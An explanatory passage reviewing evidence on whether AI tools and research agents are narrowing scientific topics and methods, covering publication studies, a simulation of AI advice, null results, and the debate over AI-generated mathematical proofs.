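These findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. Scientists usually need plenty of data on a topic before they can apply AI to it, which draws them to topics that others have already studied. But AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and then predicted structures for proteins without known ones, which made neglected topics easier to study. A biologist who uses one of these predictions without mentioning it in the title or abstract would also count as a non-AI scientist in the *Nature* study.

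But AlphaFold is one unusually successful tool in one field. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which also studied AlphaFold, cautioned that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole is limited.

### Before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in whole disciplines after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured the average difference between the terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. An outlier has little effect on this average because, in a set of 1,000 papers, each paper belongs to only 0.2% of the pairs.

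Topic diversity in mathematics and physics barely changed. In computer science it fell steadily as the field converged on deep learning and generative AI, but the decline began long before ChatGPT's release and slowed slightly afterwards. Hao and colleagues had excluded computer science because its researchers develop AI methods themselves.

The results for the health and life sciences are harder to interpret. Papers in both seemed to become more alike much faster after 2022, but Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of this to standard passages about licences, ethics approval and authors' roles. Most of the decline in diversity disappeared when they removed 105 common phrases.

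The remaining results are less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. In the health sciences, one test still favoured a faster decline in diversity after 2022 by about seven to one, although this evidence disappeared without the 2025 data. In the life sciences, the study could not rule out a faster decline. With only three years of data after ChatGPT's release, it gives good reason to doubt a sudden collapse in diversity but can't exclude a slow one. Research done mostly by AI agents, which became much more capable in 2026, would hardly appear in these records.

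Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found a less stable pattern in medicine, where the field expanded at first after ChatGPT's release and then contracted. They used titles and abstracts to measure the average distance of papers from the centre of the field. Evans is also an author of this paper.

Individual scientists have broadened their work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. On average, they published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022.

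AI may not be the reason that scientists who appear to use it work in more fields than others. Those whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI-assisted writing already worked in more fields before 2023, though their lead grew afterwards. Zheng and colleagues think that exploratory scientists were more likely to take up AI, which may then have reinforced their tendency to work across fields. They call their study descriptive and note that changes in funding and in remote collaboration after the pandemic may also have contributed.

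### Why the measures disagree

A single change can make research look both broader and narrower. Suppose a geologist, a biologist, a chemist and a physician each write two papers a year in their own field, and then each replaces one of those papers with a paper on machine learning.

| Measure | Before | After | Research seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields per scientist | 1 | 2 | Broader |
| Fields covered by the group | 4 | 5 | Broader |
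| Pairs of papers in the same field | 4 of 28 | 6 of 28 | Narrower |

Scientists could each work in more fields while their papers become more alike, so a rise in the number of fields per scientist can't show that science as a whole is broadening. Zheng and colleagues checked for this problem and found that papers in major fields had also become more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics. Scientists leaving their main field also went to a wider range of other fields. This is evidence against narrowing in biomedicine, although the study covers a selected group of scientists who had published regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release.

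High novelty scores for individual papers don't necessarily show that a field's research is becoming broader. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed 1.1 million publications from 2004 to 2024. One of their measures counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals or conferences that other papers rarely cite together. After adjusting for field, year and other differences, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth on this measure. But a dermatology paper that cites a machine-learning conference may score well simply because it uses AI. If a thousand dermatologists write such papers, each paper could look novel while dermatology as a whole becomes more uniform.

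Ding and colleagues also checked whether a paper introduced a phrase that later papers reused. AI papers were 5.0 points more likely to do so after the adjustments, although the raw figures slightly favoured non-AI papers. The advantage was only 2.3 points for papers that applied an existing AI tool, compared with 10.2 points for papers that adapted AI to a particular problem. This gap gives some support to Messeri and Crockett's concern about adopting tools that others have built. However, some of the new phrases may be little more than names for modified models.

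### Topics and methods

Most of this evidence is about the topics scientists study, while a monoculture of knowing is mainly about their methods. Scientists could study more proteins, diseases and materials than ever and still approach all of them by training a predictive model. Measures of knowledge extent, differences in terminology and the number of fields per scientist would then show healthy diversity, even though the monoculture Messeri and Crockett feared had developed.

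The few findings on methods are mixed. Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers using AI grew from 1980 to 2025, with increases ranging from about 11-fold in geology to 52-fold in biology. But these papers made up only 0.75% of the total over the whole period, which is far from dominance. Hill and Stein found that scientists determined protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with experiments instead of replacing them. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) likewise reports that scientists did not stop using older methods. The protein-structure findings are the most direct evidence against a monoculture of methods. However, structural biologists already had the equipment and training for experiments, which a new field might never acquire.

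Zheng and colleagues found a slight shift towards computing in papers that list what each author did. The share of these papers crediting someone with software work rose from 40.6% in 2020–2022 to 43.4% in 2023–2025, while the share crediting investigation, which includes doing experiments, fell. The scientists they followed also increasingly combined biomedicine with engineering. This broadens the scientists' topics, but it could mean that the same computational methods are spreading to more topics.

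Computer science papers have also become more standardized. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share following one seven-part outline, which includes method and experiments sections, rose from 1% in 2015 to 19% in 2025. The trend began before ChatGPT. A common outline also doesn't prove that researchers use the same methods. Their measure of topic diversity in the health and life sciences is poorly suited to detecting a change in methods, because they removed phrases such as "study design", "experimental design" and "statistical analysis".

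None of these studies measures whether AI is displacing interviews, fieldwork or other qualitative research, which Messeri and Crockett consider especially vulnerable. Hao and colleagues excluded psychology, sociology and political science. A better test would classify papers by method and compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late. A faster fall in the share of qualitative work among the early adopters would be much stronger evidence of displacement than another map of topics.

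### Fewer null results

A narrower science may also be worse at correcting its errors. One warning sign would be a shortage of null results, which are findings that one thing has no effect on, or relationship with, another. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 for null results. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained none. The share without null results had been falling before ChatGPT's release, perhaps because of efforts to make research more reliable, but it then rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine.

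Bao and colleagues blame language models. All 26 AI systems they tested proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did, which gives their explanation some support. Medicine also uses more AI than social science and had the larger increase. But two fields are too few to establish a pattern, and the study has no comparison group of scientists who didn't use AI. Language models might also have changed how scientists write abstracts without changing what they found. If an author asks a chatbot for a punchier summary, it may drop the sentence about a treatment that made no difference, even if the result is still in the paper.

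If null results are disappearing, the harm could be serious. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team will think the drug works. If the other 19 don't publish, readers will see one success and no failures.

Shared methods can make this worse. Bao and colleagues modelled a study's estimate as the sum of the true effect, a bias common to all studies because they use the same AI, and an error partly specific to the study. Averaging 100 studies reduces independent random errors to a tenth of their size but does not reduce the shared bias. More papers would then make scientists more confident without making them more accurate, which is the danger of a monoculture. In one simulation, a score for the field's net knowledge was 0.76 when AI did not suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. Bao and colleagues built the suppression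 into the model, so the simulation estimates how much damage it could do but is not evidence that AI suppresses null results.

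## Simulations, AI research agents and machine-made proofs

Publication records can't show what science would have looked like without AI, but researchers can simulate the same community of scientists with and without it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when AI advice makes scientists' methods more alike, and when that does harm.

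### One hundred simulated teams

The simulation has 100 agents, which can be thought of as research teams developing a drug for the same neglected disease. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular machine-learning method or a particular animal model. AI can advise on the 10 computational decisions but not on the other 10, such as how to involve patients' communities in a trial. Every strategy has a score, and the best possible score is 1.

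The search is hard because the decisions affect one another. Suppose a team makes two yes-or-no decisions and scores 0.5 for two noes, 0.3 for one yes and one no, and 0.9 for two yeses. If the team starts with two noes and tries one change at a time, either change lowers its score, so it will never reach 0.9. It is stuck at a local optimum, a strategy that no single change can improve.

In the main runs, a team has a 10% chance each round of looking at its neighbours in the network and copying the most successful one. Otherwise, it either asks the AI for advice or changes one decision within its own expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 decisions. It adopts a change only if the change raises its score. A failed attempt still uses up the round.

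Modularity measures how far the AI's half of the problem can be solved separately from the other half:

modularity = dependencies inside the half / (dependencies inside + dependencies outside)

If the value of a decision depends on 8 decisions in its own half, counting itself, and on 2 in the other half, the result is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. For a whole half, Fazelpour and colleagues add up the dependencies of all ten decisions before dividing. At a modularity of 1, a team can choose its data analysis without thinking about its animal model. At 0.6, the lowest value Fazelpour and colleagues tested, the best analysis depends heavily on choices that the AI has no information about.

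### Three kinds of advice

Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared communities that differed only in their access to AI. They measured diversity as the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, summed over the whole search.

| Advice | What the AI recommends | Diversity | When final scores improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten computational choices of the best team so far | Falls by 25% on average | Modular problems, moderate use and limited expertise |
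| Randomized | The ten computational choices of a random team from the top tenth | Falls | Modular problems, even with heavy use |
| Personalized | The one computational change that would help this team most | Holds steady or rises slightly if use is low | Most conditions |

Uniform advice reduced diversity in every setting, but the loss wasn't always harmful. At a modularity of 0.8 or more, teams that used the AI in moderation usually ended up with better strategies, because they were agreeing on something good. At 0.7 or less, the advice made little difference at best and harmed teams that used it heavily.

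The timing of the effects is more worrying, because uniform advice gave communities a substantial early lead whatever their expertise. A field that judged the tool by its first results would therefore have adopted it. But communities with expertise in only 5 decisions kept just a small part of that lead, and those with expertise in 15 often finished worse off than if they had never had AI.

Part of the harm comes from premature convergence. If everyone copies the best strategy found early in the search, nobody explores the alternatives that might have led to a better one. The rest comes from advice that doesn't fit. An analysis that works well with one team's animal model may be useless with another's, and a team that asks for it, tries it and rejects it loses a round it could have used to explore. Its neighbours then have fewer new strategies to learn from.

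Randomized advice reduces premature convergence, because teams no longer all copy the same leader. But it doesn't make the advice fit better, so it fails on less modular problems. Personalized advice reduces premature convergence and also fits better. To check that fit was what mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an AI that copied all ten choices from another team, as uniform advice does, but picked the team whose choices best suited the team asking. It did substantially better than uniform advice.

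Personalized advice was less useful on perfectly modular problems, where it gave teams no information about the half that AI couldn't handle. The gains grew markedly when three-quarters of each team's expertise lay in that half. Fazelpour and colleagues describe this as scientists adjusting how they explore, but they implemented it by changing the teams' expertise. In real science, that would mean training and hiring different people, which the career advantages that Hao and colleagues found among AI users may well discourage.

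### What the simulation leaves out

The most important idealization is that teams judge every suggestion correctly. They see a strategy's true score before adopting it, so bad advice wastes at most one round. A real laboratory may follow a bad suggestion for years, especially in areas it knows little about, where it is also most likely to want help. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect ill-fitting advice to do far more harm in practice.

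This idealization also rules out illusions of understanding, since the simulated teams have no beliefs that could be mistaken. They still form a harmful monoculture. Messeri and Crockett's argument about science as a whole therefore depends less on their psychological claims, because a community can lose valuable diversity even if none of its members overestimates what they know. But the simulation doesn't test the claim that misplaced trust drives this loss of diversity.

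The favourable results for personalized advice rest on generous assumptions too. The AI has access to a team's entire strategy, although scientists rarely write down much of what they do, and to exactly how much each change would help. A version that made mistakes did slightly worse but produced the same pattern. A more capable version that could recommend two changes at once did better. This is some evidence against Messeri and Crockett's claim that better AI won't remove the risks, at least for tools that personalize their advice.

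The simulation also covers only a limited kind of monoculture. Nearly all the communities ended up with every team using the same strategy, with or without AI, so the simulation is about how soon scientists agree. Because all the teams work on one problem, it can't show scientists abandoning questions that don't suit AI, which is a large part of what Messeri and Crockett fear.

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model of how scientists choose questions when their rewards depend on how useful their discoveries are to people who use AI to fill the gaps between known results. In the model, scientists ignore a weak AI, choose less novel projects to suit a moderately capable one, and become more ambitious only when the AI is strong.

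*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which nearly the opposite order holds for companies. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies can at first attempt more radical innovations, but beyond some point they may retreat to incremental ones because rivals with the same tools will soon overtake them. Both models could be right, since one varies how far AI can reach and the other varies how much of the work it does. We can't tell from either model which stage science has reached.

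### AI that proposes the research

An AI research agent carries out several steps of research with little human direction, so it could narrow science even if no scientist takes its advice. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from such systems across 155 research areas in 12 fields. For each idea, they gave the system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for something new.

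The ideas came from systems with five different designs. The simplest was a single request to a language model. One of the most elaborate was Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. All but the simplest could search for more papers. Four fairly small open-weight models generated about 99% of the ideas, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generated the rest.

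Tang and Yang placed the ideas on a map of meaning, as Hao and colleagues did with papers, and measured breadth as the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. The AI ideas scored 0.554, which was 7.5% less spread out than the human papers used as starting points, which scored 0.599. The difference appeared with every design and model.

The choice of comparison probably explains some of this. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie between them, much as an average lies between the numbers averaged, so a set of such ideas would be closer together than the original papers even if every idea were excellent.

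Tang and Yang also compared the AI's ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The human papers were farther from the starting point, at an average distance of 0.410, compared with 0.322 for the AI's ideas. This comparison is better because both groups were building on earlier work, but it is also biased. A scientist may cite one of the five papers for a statistical technique while studying something else entirely, whereas the AI had instructions to work from all five.

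Given the same five papers on machine learning with networks, three of the designs produced ideas called "PolyWalker", "PolyWalk-LR" and "PolyDiff-GNN". Across the study, 90.4% of the ideas contained a method absent from the five papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. New questions were more common in sociology and business. The systems were good at finding new ways to approach existing problems, which fits the worry that AI will leave new questions unasked.

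Mixing models widened the range of ideas a little. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes more than a third of the gap with the human papers and partly supports Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal for teams of varied AI models. Greater ability did not widen the range. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of any model, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, but only its ideas resembled papers about as highly cited as the later human work. A model can apparently produce better individual ideas and a narrower range of them. However, Tang and Yang ran GPT-5.4 only 2,400 times, on papers from a single year, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

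In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that "cognitive monoculture" and opacity are among the present limitations of AI scientists. They also expect AI to speed up research most where computers can check the results, because clinical trials and particle accelerators will stay slow and expensive. This could shift research towards those fields even if AI systems' ideas became as varied as people's.

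### Correct proofs that few people understand

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where computers can check the results. It was also the only one of Tang and Yang's 12 fields in which the AI ideas were no narrower than the human papers. Mathematics is an unusually clean test of the claim that scientists will produce more while understanding less. In most sciences, someone who complains that nobody understands an AI's result may really suspect that it is wrong. But when a computer has checked every step of a proof, mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true without understanding why.

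Output has clearly increased. OpenAI's September 2026 notice *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on 28 August had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

Three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against the way AI companies were treating mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

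The declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them was never the main goal. Famous problems served as landmarks because, in the past, anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until it was fit for a textbook. AI can supply a solution without the new insight or the years of discussion. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and they warn that AI's ideas will "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

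*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof so long that no individual can fully absorb it.

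This is a good example, but it doesn't quite fit AI proofs. No one person understood the whole classification, but each part had an author who presumably understood it at the time of writing. An AI can produce a proof without anyone having understood any of it. Nguyen is right that a group of mathematicians can still work through such a proof afterwards, but the medallists doubt whether mathematicians will have the time and motivation as new proofs arrive faster and faster.

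Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that users of mathematics need more than answers, because people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. An engineer who asks a precise question may get a correct proof about the wrong thing, and it often takes someone who understands the area to notice that a different question would have been more useful. If Cohn is right, a shortage of understanding will eventually make the answers less useful.

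When a machine proves a theorem, the share of known results that anyone understands falls, but nobody understands less than before. Understanding itself would decline only if mathematicians lost skills or stopped training successors. *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026) describes such a future, in which output rises sharply for a while as independent human research dwindles. This is still a warning rather than an observed decline, because the AI results are only months old and mathematicians take years to train.

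### Asking people to explain

OpenAI has since changed how it releases results, partly to help people understand them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October 2026, promises clearer explanations and better citations in future papers, and draws on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published with three new results on 26 October 2026, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand each result. This partly addresses the medallists' complaint, though it relies on experts dropping their own research to study OpenAI's.

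Universities could also ask mathematicians to show that they understand their own work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose relying more on talks, discussion and oral examination when departments hire mathematicians and train graduate students. As in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, people who overrate their understanding may discover this when they try to explain what they think they know. An AI can write a speaker's script, but it is much harder to prepare for questions from a live audience, such as what happens if one assumption changes. Talks and oral examinations also take far more of other people's time than reading a list of publications.

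### Knowing what one doesn't understand

A mathematician who says that nobody yet understands a proof has no illusion of understanding it, and neither does a company that calls its manuscripts raw data. The medallists raised the alarm within days. Much of what has happened in mathematics is therefore a known lack of understanding, which is a different problem from the illusions Messeri and Crockett described. It may also be easier to fix, because people who know that something is missing can look for it.

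The illusion of understanding is more likely in an author who reads a polished AI proof, agrees with each line and feels that the whole proof makes sense. An author can follow every step without knowing why the steps are there, and could easily feel the same way with or without that knowledge. Questions from a live audience might reveal whether the author has it, but it isn't clear how common authors with this illusion are.

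People outside mathematics could be misled in another way, because for centuries a solved problem reliably meant that somebody had understood something new. A funder who still assumes this will conclude from the list of solved problems that mathematicians understand far more than they did a year ago.

Mathematicians may also be better than other scientists at noticing the gap, since they expect a proof to explain as well as convince. Scientists who judge models mainly by their predictions may not have this habit of expecting an explanation.
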